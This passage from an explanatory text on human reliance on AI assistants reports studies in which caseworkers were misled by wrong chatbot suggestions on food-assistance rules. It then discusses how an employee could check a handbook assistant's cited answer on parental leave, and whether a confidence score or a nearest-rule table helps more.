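People who know the subject can also be misled. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, with an average of about four years' experience. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions on the rules of SNAP, the American food assistance programme. A control group of 31 worked without a chatbot and got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw a prepared chatbot suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 per cent.

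The comparison below covers the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers.

| Caseworkers who answered correctly, in per cent | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 questions | 38.0 | 72.9 | 18.5 |
| The four easy questions | 75.0 | 85.4 | 29.7 |

On the easy questions, wrong suggestions evidently led many caseworkers to give up an answer they would otherwise have got right. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They also ignored good advice, answering only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was correct.

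Some questions depended on a detail about the client, much as the leave question depends on the country of the contract. For example, an older client may deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, but a younger client without a disability may not. Caseworkers did worse on these questions, with or without suggestions.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that quoting the policy word for word could help, but they did not test citations, and they caution that caseworkers may lack the time or motivation to check the quote. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, describe a related assistant that cites its sources and had a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers. Its answers were at the reading level of the last years of American high school and the policy manuals were at college level, so opening a source can mean reading a much harder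 text. Showing the relevant sentence beside the answer would probably help.

### Checking the answer about the Polish contract

Suppose the reply is "You get sixteen weeks at full pay" and the link leads to the passage on German contracts. The employee can check four things:

| Check | What she finds | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Country | The passage covers German contracts | The rule does not apply to her Polish contract |
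| Date | The handbook is from January | There may be a newer rule |
| Scope | The passage covers all employees on German contracts | It does not extend to employees on other contracts |
| Claim | No sentence gives a number of weeks for Polish contracts | The passage is about her subject but does not support the answer |

The country is the easiest detail for her to check because she knows which contract she has. But if the link shows only "sixteen weeks at full pay", without the heading "German contracts", she has to open the full page to see the problem.

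A date beside the answer would save her another search. Nava PBC, which developed the caseworkers' assistant, reports that the caseworkers wanted a visible "last updated" date on every answer. For a handbook, this should be the date the company last confirmed the rule, because the date a program last copied the file could make an old rule look new.

A record for the right country may still not apply to the user. A Polish rule might apply only after two years' service, or a saved reply might describe an exception made for one colleague.

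A user can check the claim by finding the sentence that would support the answer on its own and seeing whether the reply has dropped a word such as "usually". The same check works when the reply denies the question's premise. A list of the German and British rules, for instance, does not support such a denial.

The citation experiment by Khan and Bhuyan showed that passing these checks does not prove that the model used the cited passage. This matters less to the employee than to an engineer looking for faults, because the employee mainly needs to know that a current rule supports the answer and applies to her.

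She can still miss a difference if she doesn't know it matters. If she is on secondment from Berlin, for instance, she might reject the German rule even though it applies to her. Feeling knowledgeable may not help her either. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who rated their own expertise more highly were not measurably better at judging the models' answers.

### A confidence percentage or the nearest rule

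Instead of leaving her to find the differences, the assistant could show its nearest rule beside her question:

| | Her question | Nearest rule found |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Parental leave at full pay | Parental leave at full pay |
| Contract | Polish | German |
| Length of service | Not given | No condition stated |
| Date | Today | January 2026 |

A bare figure such as "87 per cent confident" is shorter, and if it is accurate, she can weigh it against the harm of a mistake. But she can't tell from it what might be wrong, and it may be high because the model has overlooked the country. Gosciak and colleagues also cite earlier research in which confidence scores did not improve accuracy when people and models made similar mistakes.

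The table lets her use what she knows about her own contract. For an estimate based on a past case, such as the office move, the table could list the number of desks and the access to the lift, if someone had recorded them. But a table may make the reply look more thorough and increase trust in a wrong answer, as longer explanations did.

None of these experiments tested such a table with people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) comes close, with prompts that explain an AI's prediction by showing two nearest examples from its training data. But the prompts are written for a language model playing a study participant, and they don't point out how the examples differ from the new case, so they provide little evidence of how an employee would react.

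A company could run its own test using answers to questions about rules it has deleted from its records and rules it has kept. Some employees would see the answers with a percentage and others with the table, and the company would count how many wrong answers each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected. Suppose people accept 78 per cent of wrong answers with the percentage and 68 per cent with the table, a difference as large as the one sources made in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The company would need about 300 judgments of wrong answers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and more if each employee judges several answers. The participants should not come from the personnel department, because its staff might recognise a wrong rule without looking at the percentage or the table.
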